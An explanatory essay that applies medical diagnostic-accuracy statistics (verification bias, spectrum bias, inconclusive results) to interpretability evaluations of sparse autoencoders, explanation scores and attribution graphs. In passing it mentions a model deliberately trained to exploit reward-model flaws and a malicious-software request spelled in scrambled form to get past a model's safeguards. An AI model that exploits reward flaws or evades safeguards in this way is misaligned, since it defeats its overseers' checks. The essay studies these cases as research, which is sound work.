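# How partial coverage biases the apparent accuracy of interpretability methods

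## How the accuracy of medical tests and of model explanations is measured

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Researchers explain particular parts of a network and then measure how accurate the explanations are, but these measurements seldom cover the whole network. Some parts never get an explanation, others respond too rarely to test, and the test data often over-represent inputs on which a part responds strongly. The published accuracy therefore applies only to the selected parts and inputs, and the selection can raise or lower it.

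Medical statisticians have worked on the same kind of problem since the 1970s. Studies of diagnostic tests also have incomplete data, because some patients never have the biopsy that would show whether the test was right, and some have scans that no radiologist can read. Statisticians named the resulting errors and derived corrections for several of them. How much of that work applies to neural networks depends first on what each field means by accuracy.

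### Measuring a medical test

A study of diagnostic accuracy compares the results of the index test, which is the test under investigation, with those of a reference standard on the same people. The reference standard is a procedure, such as a biopsy, whose result the study treats as the truth. Older writing calls it the "gold standard", but Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, explains that researchers moved to the plainer term because these procedures can also be wrong. Accuracy calculations still assume a perfect reference standard, as Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) point out in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, so every disagreement counts against the index test.

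Each person falls into one of four cells. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present (reference standard) | Disease absent (reference standard) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index test positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Index test negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged people who have the disease (80 of 170, or 47%). Medical authors usually call precision the positive predictive value, and computer scientists usually call sensitivity recall.

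So a test with respectable sensitivity and specificity gives more false alarms than true ones. Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table. Precision uses the top row, which mixes people from both columns, and so it depends on how many people each column holds. If p is the prevalence, meaning the share of people who have the disease, then

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

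Here is the same invented test in four populations:

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 90% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 90% | 0.08% |

Sensitivity and specificity do not necessarily change with prevalence, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes them as generally stable for a given test. Trevethan warns against treating any of these measures as a fixed attribute of a test. This caution seems right, because the groups with and without the disease can change in make-up as well as in size. A study that recruits only severe cases, for example, will usually find a higher sensitivity than the test has among mild cases, an error called spectrum bias.

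Because precision depends on prevalence, it is affected by how a study recruits people. Many studies recruit a group of patients and a separate group of healthy controls, in whatever ratio suits the investigator. Pavlou and colleagues note that such a study cannot measure precision directly, because the ratio in the data no longer reflects how common the disease is. The percentage calculated from the top row of the table applies only to a population with the same ratio of patients to healthy people as the study.

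People also confuse sensitivity with precision. Trevethan attributes this to confusion of the inverse, a logical error like concluding that a four-legged animal is probably a dog because dogs usually have four legs. In one example Trevethan cites from the literature, a test for a shoulder complaint had a sensitivity of 96% but a specificity of 7%. It flagged nearly everybody, and its precision was 15%.

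### What interpretability methods explain

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers.

A neuron is easiest to interpret if it stands for one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a neuron that would take a large value on the word "blue", stay near zero elsewhere, and shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when a researcher changed its value. Many real neurons instead respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, which researchers call polysemanticity. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* by Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), this is probably because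 models represent more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept a combination of neurons instead of one of its own.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo that mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list that is almost entirely zeros, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for these networks, give the basic version, which in slightly simplified notation is:

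h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the original list of activations, h is the long sparse list and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in h, and λ sets the balance between them. Shu and colleagues write that a heavier penalty on activity loses information about x, while a lighter one leaves h less sparse and harder to interpret.

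Here, each entry of h is a feature, and a feature fires on a token when its entry is above zero. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with sparse autoencoders of up to 262,000 features per layer, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

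The training loss rewards only faithful reconstruction and sparsity, so training does not show whether a given feature matches anything a person would recognise. Nobody has a list of the features a model should contain, either. Researchers therefore need a separate procedure to explain features and grade the explanations.

Neurons and features describe what a model represents, while a circuit describes how it computes something. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph, with nodes such as features or attention heads and edges that represent the flow of information between them. (An attention head is a unit that moves information from one token's position to another's.) Their standard example is a pair of attention heads that together let the model pick up a pattern from earlier in its input. Most current methods for finding circuits trace the computation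 behind one specific output token, so the evidence for a circuit is at first limited to particular prompts. From here on, "component" means any part of a network that a method tries to explain, including neurons, features and circuits.

### Explaining a feature and scoring the explanation

Nobody can read through millions of features by hand, so in May 2023 a team at OpenAI used language models to explain neurons (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the three models involved in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes. The subject model contains the neuron. The explainer model receives examples of text that activate the neuron and writes a short explanation. The simulator model receives only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activations on test passages. The explanation's score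 measures how well these predictions match the actual activations. OpenAI's team ran the subject model on 50,000 passages and gave the explainer the 20 that activated the neuron most.

Paulo and colleagues built an open-source version for features. They run 10 million tokens of text through the subject model and its sparse autoencoder and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they then pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, highlight the tokens on which it fired, list how strongly it fired on each, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. One feature fires in passages with phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The language model's explanation was, in short, prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with the sense of a return or reversal. A scorer model then receives the explanation, without the example passages,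 and predicts which passages in a new set make the feature fire.

Three kinds of score are in common use, and they differ in what the scorer has to predict:

- For a simulation score, the scorer predicts how strongly the component activates on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the predictions bear no linear relation to the truth.
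- For a detection score, the scorer reads whole passages and decides for each one whether the feature fires anywhere in it.
- For a fuzzing score, the scorer reads passages in which some tokens carry marks, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that the explanation describes.

Paulo and colleagues observe that detection is the easier task, because the scorer can succeed without knowing which token matters. They also estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with one mid-sized open model, would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation.

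Detection fits the medical table fairly well. The index test is the scorer using the explanation, and its positive result is "the feature fires here". The reference standard is the activation that the subject model actually produced. A biopsy is expensive and sometimes dangerous, but a computer can record the true activation on any passage cheaply and without error. Running the scorer is the expensive part, so researchers limit its use. Gaps in the data probably result more from that limit and from filters on which features qualify than from a lack of recorded activations.

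This advantage applies only to judging where a component fires. A reference standard is harder to obtain for whether an explanation also captures what the component does to the model's output. Atkinson and Feucht describe the test that OpenAI's team considered better, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes. This test required too many resources for routine use, and the team mostly relied on correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later tested the explanations from OpenAI's project for both activation and causal effect. It treated each explanation as a claim that a neuron activates on all and only the strings that fit the description. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

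Sensitivity measures whether an explanation covers all the inputs that activate a neuron, and precision measures whether it covers only those inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows why both are needed with a hypothetical neuron that activates on pictures of pets, both dogs and cats. The explanation "pet" does well on both measures. "Animal" has perfect sensitivity because it covers every picture that activates the neuron, but it is far too broad. "Dog" has perfect precision because every dog picture activates the neuron, but it misses the cats.

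To get a single number out of detection or fuzzing, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, uses balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Medicine has nearly the same quantity in the Youden index, the subject of *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, report the area under the curve instead, which is the chance that the scorer ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A detection score of 0.85 can therefore mean different things in different papers. (Both of these works also question how reliable the scorers are, which is a separate problem from coverage.)

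All of these summaries leave out prevalence, which matters a great deal for features. When Paulo and colleagues compare ways of writing explanations, they score each feature on 100 passages where it fires and 100 where it does not, though they estimate that firing passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text. As in the patients-and-controls design, the investigators chose the ratio. Suppose a scorer flags 80 of the firing passages and 10 of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, and its precision within the test set is 89%. If one passage in 10,000 fires in ordinary text, a million passages would contain 100 firing ones. At the same rates, the scorer would flag 80 of those along with about 100,000 others, so fewer than one flagged passage in a thousand would be right.

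Even with no errors on the 100 non-firing passages, an explanation could have a true error rate of up to about 3% on such passages. Because the feature fires so rarely, that rate would still make almost every flagged passage a false alarm. The balanced score does measure how well an explanation separates two groups of equal size, but it is a poor guide to how well the explanation would work for finding places where the feature fires in a large body of text.

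The word "sensitivity" can be misleading. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) takes passages on which a feature fires, has a language model write new texts that resemble them, and defines the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts on which it also fires. This definition treats the resemblance as the truth and the feature as the test. In the arrangement above, the feature's firing is the truth and the explanation is the test, so the paper's measure is closer to precision, which is the share of texts fitting the explanation that make the feature fire. Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated most of the texts that failed to trigger a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples.

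### The scored part and the rest

OpenAI's project covered an unusually large share of the model. It released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Averaging only those neurons would have given a score above 0.8. In one layer that Atkinson and Feucht cite, the average over all neurons was 0.147.

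Explanation scores have since become a routine way to compare sparse autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues include one in SAEBench, a set of measures they ran on more than 200 sparse autoencoders. But many evaluations now score a filtered sample. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports the mean score of 100 features drawn at random from a "pool of interpretable features", those that pass filters on activation strength and on the number of contexts in which they appear. Because the draw is random, the mean is a fair estimate for the pool, but it doesn't measure the features that the filters removed. Tian and colleagues started their main analysis with 10,000 features from one large sparse autoencoder and kept 2,061. The rest fired on too few passages or stopped firing once the passages were shortened. Excluding them is sensible, since nobody can test a feature without examples of it, but the team acknowledges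 that the filtering may bias the results towards simpler features.

Whether a high score on some features also holds for the unscored ones depends on why those were not scored. If the scored features were chosen at random, they can represent the rest. If features go unscored because they are rare or hard to explain, the score may overstate the method's accuracy, by an amount that cannot be estimated from the scored features alone. Medicine has a developed theory for both situations, including verification bias, which arises when a test's own result influences who gets the reference standard.

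Applying that theory to interpretability is an inference. Searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no paper that applies verification bias or spectrum bias to interpretability scores, though a blog or forum post may have done so. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports sensitivity and specificity for attempts to correct a language model's errors on clinical cases, but it does not use medicine's theory of missing cases. Van der Ben and colleagues come closer by noting that the choice of text introduces "a small selection bias" because it determines which features can be scored. In the small model they studied, 258 features fired in at least one of four text collections, but only 190 fired in all four.

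## What coverage means and how it changes a reported score

Coverage is the share of a stated population that enters a score. A study can cover all of one population and very little of another. OpenAI's project scored every neuron in GPT-2, for example, but only on a small part of the text that GPT-2 could read. Three populations come up repeatedly in interpretability research:

- The components of a network. Tian and colleagues kept 2,061 of 10,000 features for their main analysis.
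- The inputs to one component. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a model but scored each feature on only 200 passages.
- The prompts on which a circuit might operate. Researchers usually trace a circuit on only one of them at a time.

### What counts as the test and what counts as the truth

Interpretability evaluations can fit the medical pattern (cases, an index test and a reference standard) in three ways, and each makes a different bias likely. This mapping is also an inference.

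| Arrangement | Case | Index test | Reference standard | Bias to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature as test | A passage | The feature fires | A label showing whether the passage contains a concept | Verification bias |
| Explanation as test | A passage | A scorer uses the explanation to predict firing | The recorded activation | Spectrum bias |
| Component as case | A component | The method produces an explanation | A check of whether the explanation is right | Exclusion of uninterpretable results |

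Swapping the test and the truth also swaps sensitivity and precision. Suppose 100 passages mention dogs, and a feature fires on 60 of them and on 20 passages that don't mention dogs. As a test for dogs, the feature has a sensitivity of 60% (60 of 100) and a precision of 75% (60 of 80). As a test for whether the feature fires, the explanation "mentions of dogs" has a sensitivity of 75% and a precision of 60%. A reader who sees only the word "precision" cannot tell which figure it refers to.

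Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used features to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They compared the best single feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled prompts. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data, while single features did worse.

Every prompt in that comparison had a label whether or not the feature fired, so verification bias could not arise. It arises when a researcher reads only the passages on which a feature fires, because the researcher then sees the false alarms but none of the passages the feature missed.

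Easy cases can also distort this arrangement. In an early version of the Google DeepMind data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so the feature reflected a difference between the datasets rather than harmful intent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a similar case from a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues of a model trained on chess games. Features from an early layer appeared to recover the board moderately well, with a score of 0.52, although linear probes found little information about the board there. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares.

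With the explanation as the test, the truth is easy to record, as the previous section described. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the usual score as:

score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

M is the number of test passages, yₘ is 1 if the feature fires in passage m and 0 otherwise, ŷₘ is the scorer's prediction, and the bracket equals 1 when the two agree. The paper describes this as average precision, but the formula gives accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Accuracy depends heavily on which passages are in the test. If the feature does not fire in nine out of ten passages, a scorer that always predicts "no" gets 0.9. The likely problem is spectrum bias, because investigators choose the passages and often favour those on which the feature responds strongly.

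When the cases are components, each component contributes one result, such as its explanation score. A published average of these scores can have gaps at two levels, because each component's score can omit some passages and some components can have no score at all. The average leaves out components without a score, just as a medical study can leave out patients whose scans are unreadable. Filters that researchers apply before scoring can exclude many components in this way.

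### How much a partial score overstates accuracy

The size of the error follows from simple arithmetic. Give component i an accuracy qᵢ and a weight wᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. If every one of N components counts equally, each weight is 1/N. Accuracy over the whole population is then

A = Σ wᵢqᵢ

Now split the sum. Let c be the total weight of the covered components, Q₁ their average accuracy, and Q₀ the average accuracy of the uncovered ones. Then

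A = cQ₁ + (1 − c)Q₀

A study of the covered part reports Q₁. It therefore overstates accuracy over the whole population by

Q₁ − A = (1 − c)(Q₁ − Q₀)

The overstatement is zero if the study covers everything, or if the method is equally accurate on the covered and uncovered parts. A negative value means the study understates the method's accuracy, because the uncovered part was easier. The same formula works for inputs and prompts if accuracy is measured as an average over cases, but it does not apply directly to a correlation or an area under the curve computed from pooled data.

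Suppose a method covers 70% of features, with an accuracy of 0.85 on those and 0.55 on the others. Its accuracy over all features is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.76, so the reported figure of 0.85 is 0.09 too high. In a real study, the investigators know the coverage c and the accuracy on covered features Q₁, but not the accuracy on uncovered features Q₀, so they can only determine a range for the overall accuracy A.

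Partial coverage can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that one method scores 0.90 on the half of the features it covers, and another scores 0.82 on the 90% it covers. The first looks better. If both score 0.5 on whatever they leave out, which for balanced accuracy is no better than guessing, the results over all features are:

| Invented method | Reported score | Coverage | Score on the rest | Score over all features |
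|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.90 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Broad | 0.82 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.788 |

The selective method would still score higher if both methods scored above 0.72 on the parts they leave out. Whether that is plausible depends on why the features are missing. A method that skips half the features to save computing time could easily score 0.72 or more on them, but one that skips features because it found no convincing explanation for them probably could not.

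### Weighting features by how often they fire

So far A has weighted every feature equally, which makes it the expected score of a feature picked at random from the list. But a person who types a prompt and looks up the features active on it will see frequent features far more often than rare ones. Smith and colleagues argue that an average should reflect this, and recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it fires.

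The change can be large. In the example with 70% coverage, if each uncovered feature fires 3.5 times as often as each covered one, the uncovered 30% of features produce 60% of all firings, and weighted coverage is 0.4. If accuracy does not vary with frequency within either part, A falls from 0.76 to 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.67. With the same explanations, the reported score of 0.85 is now 0.18 too high, twice the previous error.

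When the missing features are rare, weighting by how often features fire raises coverage instead. Tian and colleagues' 2,061 features were 21% of their starting set by number. To use a made-up figure, if each of the other features had fired a tenth as often, the 2,061 would have produced 72% of all firings.

Smith and colleagues support their argument with an extreme case, a sparse autoencoder in which nearly every feature detects one specific pair of adjacent tokens, while the few others reconstruct the activations. The pair detectors are trivial to explain. If, to use invented numbers, 99,000 pair detectors score 1 and the 1,000 other features score 0, the plain average is 0.99. But if one pair detector and 500 of the other features fire on a typical token, the frequency-weighted average is about 0.002.

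The team found a milder version of this problem in several designs of sparse autoencoder that they trained, each with about 131,000 features. More frequent features tended to have worse explanation scores. The plain average score showed no clear pattern across the designs, but the weighted average generally fell as more features were active at once. A version trained to avoid very frequent features also tended to do better on the weighted average. In earlier work, the team had sampled features uniformly and left out the rarest. They now recommend reporting both averages.

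Frequency weighting also makes scores easier to compare between sparse autoencoders of different sizes, an advantage the team does not mention. Larger autoencoders often split one general feature into several specific ones. Suppose a feature splits into ten, which divide its firings among them and each receive its old score. The plain average changes because that score now counts ten times, but the frequency-weighted average stays the same.

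But a feature's frequency depends on the text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. One feature represented those flaws, and in ordinary text it fired almost only on passages that discussed them. When the researchers formatted short questions as a conversation between a human and an assistant, it fired on all 100 of them, compared with 1 of 100 without that format. An average weighted by frequency would therefore give this feature far more weight if frequency were measured on conversations rather than on ordinary text, where its weight would be close to zero.

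Frequency is also not always the right measure of importance. It suits claims about what a person will typically see in a model, but someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour may care most about a feature that fires once in a million tokens. Claims about rare hazards require weights based on how much harm a missed feature could do.

### The variance that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

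Explanation scores cover only what a sparse autoencoder has turned into features. Its reconstruction is imperfect, so part of the original activation belongs to no feature. Researchers usually measure this part as the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

As before, x is the original activation and x̂ is the reconstruction. The average activation is x̄, and E denotes an average over tokens. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. It measures the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures, which is not the same as the share of the model that the features cover.

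Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that reading on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all from among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. The feature frequencies they used imply that the most frequent 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings. A single autoencoder's coverage could therefore be about 8% by number of features, 55% by firings or 71% by variance.

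Coverage depended on the method's design as well as on how common each feature was. When every feature was equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of the features, while another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining 67% of the variance. The experiment shows that a method can explain much of the variance and still have very low coverage, but the percentages may not carry over to language models because the artificial features, unlike real concepts, were independent of one another.

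In real models, one direction can dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few activations take enormous values on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they examined, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. They split the unexplained variance with a formula of the same form as the one for A:

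FVU(total) = w × FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(everything else)

Here w is the dominant direction's share of the variance. Unlike most studies of explanations, this one measured both parts. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The variance outside that direction has a weight (1 − w) of only about 0.0011, so the unexplained third of it is just 0.04% of the total variance.

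The model uses the dominant direction in its attention mechanism, so reconstructing that direction well has some value, but most of what researchers hope to explain lies outside it.

The size of the problem varies widely among published autoencoders. For Gemma Scope 2, a collection Google released in 2025, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. The ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 in three other collections. For Qwen Scope it was 98.8, but it fell to about 1.03 when they removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme sizes. Qwen Scope's developers had also removed such activations during training. Leaving out these few activations made the score more informative because they had dominated the average.

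Larger autoencoders leave less variance unexplained, up to a point. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to one layer of the model Gemma 2 9B:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

where d is the number of features. By this formula, 16,000 features leave about 31% of the variance unexplained and a million leave about 22%. However many features one adds, the figure stays above 18.6%, but this floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes that the team measured. Engels and colleagues also found that the contexts with large errors in small autoencoders mostly still had large errors in big ones. This suggests that the unexplained part differs systematically from the explained part, so Q₀ may differ from Q₁ as well.

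A small share of the variance can also have a large effect on behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a model's internal representation of a concept into two parts, one carrying only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped that part for the matching part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment, which used proprietary models, but it gives a reason not to treat explained variance as the share of behaviour explained.

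### Attribution graphs and the prompts they explain

Reconstruction errors also limit what researchers can learn about circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a widely used method for finding circuits. The method relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of one of the model's processing layers from that layer's input. Researchers substitute transcoder features for the neurons in these layers to build a replacement model that is easier to interpret. They then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt. Its nodes include tokens, active features and possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another.

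The replacement model does not match the original exactly. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the team's largest transcoder had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. To make up the difference on each prompt, the team adds error nodes to the graph. An error node influences other nodes, but nobody can interpret it or trace where it came from.

The team measures how much of a graph depends on error nodes with a replacement score. They first ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges coming into each node so that they add up to 1. If M is the resulting matrix of edge strengths, then

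B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

gives the total influence of each node on every other node along paths of any length (I is the identity matrix). The replacement score is the influence of the prompt's tokens on the output. It equals the chance that a random walk backwards from the output, following stronger edges more often, ends at a token and not at an error node. A second measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit for the share of the important nodes' input that comes from something other than error nodes.

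Errors accumulate along a path. If error nodes supplied a fifth of every node's input, completeness would be 0.80, but a three-step path would avoid them only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A graph can therefore have a high completeness score even when most of its long chains of reasoning pass through an error node.

Published scores vary with the model and the prompts:

- For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues show a graph with a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Shi and colleagues list the 0.61 as a result for the method as a whole, which is itself a small example of a figure losing its population.
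- *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

An average over layers can also hide large differences between them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two transcoder designs on the open model Qwen3-8B. One activates the same number of features in every layer, while the other, the paper's own design, can use more features in the harder layers. Averaged over 36 layers, the fixed design left 27.64% of the variance unexplained and the flexible one left 27.07%. But the fixed design left more than 40% unexplained in layers 15 to 19, and it did better than the flexible one in each of the last nine layers. A researcher interested only in those nine layers would do better with the fixed design, even though the flexible one has the lower average when all layers count equally.

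A high replacement score does not guarantee a good explanation either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of the original neurons has a perfect score of 1.0, because nothing has been replaced and so there are no errors. But many of those neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. In the formula, c is 1 and Q₁ may still be low.

The scores also leave out whatever the method does not try to explain. Ameisen and colleagues take as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happened through attention. No error node marks such a gap,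 so it does not lower the score.

Prompt coverage can also bias a reported score. In one test, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The team drew the prompts at random but kept only those where the original model was right and less than 80% confident, to remove "boring" tokens. The replacement model would probably do better on the very predictable tokens that this filter removed, so the 50% may understate its accuracy on ordinary text.

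The case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku were much more selective. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call this hard to quantify. They describe their published examples as a biased sample that shows only that certain mechanisms exist. The team also chose which prompts to try, and these may not resemble the prompts users send. Multiplying the one-quarter figure by a replacement score or an explained variance would not give an overall share of the model explained because, as Shi and colleagues note, the three figures have different denominators.

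The failures were probably not random. Ameisen and colleagues discuss a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. If that is typical, attribution graphs will fail most often on unusual prompts, including the attacks that safety researchers most want to understand.

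Failures also make it hard to say how common a mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chose a rhyming word before starting the line that ends with it. They found features for these planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. The true share of poems with planning could therefore be anywhere from about half to all.

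## Leaving out components that could not be interpreted

When a feature never fires on their text, or its explanation is too vague to use, interpretability researchers can leave it out of the accuracy calculation or find a way to count it. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests face a similar choice when a patient's scan is too blurred to read or a blood test falls between normal and abnormal. Dropping these patients instead of counting them can greatly change how accurate the test appears.

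### Kinds of inconclusive result

*Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (Simel, Feussner and colleagues, 1987) defines three kinds of test result that are neither positive nor negative. Two of the definitions use the likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with the disease who get a certain result divided by the share of people without the disease who get it. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the disease, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

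- An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet the minimum standard, such as a urine test on a contaminated sample.
- An intermediate result has a likelihood ratio between that of a negative result and that of a positive one.
- An indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the probability of disease stays where it was.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, made a simpler distinction between invalid results and valid inconclusive ones. An invalid result is missing or unreadable. A valid inconclusive result comes from a test that worked properly but was not clearly positive or negative. Repeating the test often separates the two. If a urine sample is contaminated, a fresh one will usually fix the problem, but a patient with a borderline blood test will probably get another borderline result.

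Repeating a test doesn't always produce a valid result, though. If a patient's appendix lies behind the bowel, an ultrasound operator may struggle to see it on every attempt, and the patient may need a different kind of test.

Medical researchers often fail to report inconclusive results. Shinkins and colleagues looked at 22 reviews covering 1,156 accuracy studies and found that only 35% of the studies reported inconclusive results adequately.

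### When leaving results out does no harm

The effect of leaving out unreadable results depends on why they were unreadable. Begg, Greenes and Iglewicz described three possibilities in 1986, which Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) summarise in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. Results can be unreadable at random, for reasons that depend only on whether the patient has the disease, or for reasons that are also related to what the test would have shown.

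If results are unreadable at random, the remaining patients are a random sample and every measure of accuracy stays correct on average.

If readability depends only on whether a person has the disease, leaving out unreadable results still doesn't bias sensitivity or specificity. The invented test from earlier flags 80 of 100 people with a disease and 90 of 900 without it. Suppose that results are unreadable for a random 10% of the people with the disease and a random 30% of those without it. Among people with readable results, the test flags 72 of the 90 with the disease, which is still 80%, and 63 of the 630 without it, which is still 10%. But precision rises from 47% to 53% (72 of 135), because a larger share of the healthy people was left out.

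Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, give the general argument. Let T be 1 for a positive result, D be 1 if the patient has the disease, and M be 1 if the result is unreadable. If T and M are independent among people with the disease, then

P(T = 1 | D = 1, M = 0) = P(T = 1 | D = 1)

The left side is the sensitivity among readable results, and the right side is the sensitivity among everyone. The same argument works for specificity. This is a case of what statisticians call "missing at random", which means that the chance a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, given what the researchers recorded.

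Leaving out unreadable results does distort sensitivity if the hardest results to read are also the ones the test would get wrong. In the invented example, the test misses 20 people with the disease. If ten of those 20 have unreadable results and everyone else's are readable, the sensitivity rises from 80% to 89% (80 of 90), although the test has not improved.

Researchers cannot tell from the data alone which possibility applies, because nobody knows what an unreadable test would have shown. They have to look for why tests were unreadable. Shinkins and colleagues mention a heart ultrasound study in which heavy calcium deposits on a valve, which are part of the disease process, were related to whether investigators could read the image.

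### Two examples from CT scanning

CT angiography uses X-rays and an injected dye to show whether the heart's arteries have narrowed. Its usual reference standard is conventional angiography, which requires a catheter. *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a doctoral thesis by Schütz (2013), reports a review of 120 studies that compared the two methods. The studies handled unreadable scans in very different ways, but 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to calculate accuracy with and without those scans.

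Pooled sensitivity was 98.2% when unreadable scans were left out. It fell to 92.7% under intention to diagnose, an approach that includes every patient meant to have the test. This approach counts an unreadable scan as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. The likelihood ratio of a positive scan also fell from 9.1 to 4.4. Schütz concludes that intention to diagnose gives a more realistic picture of how useful a test is in practice.

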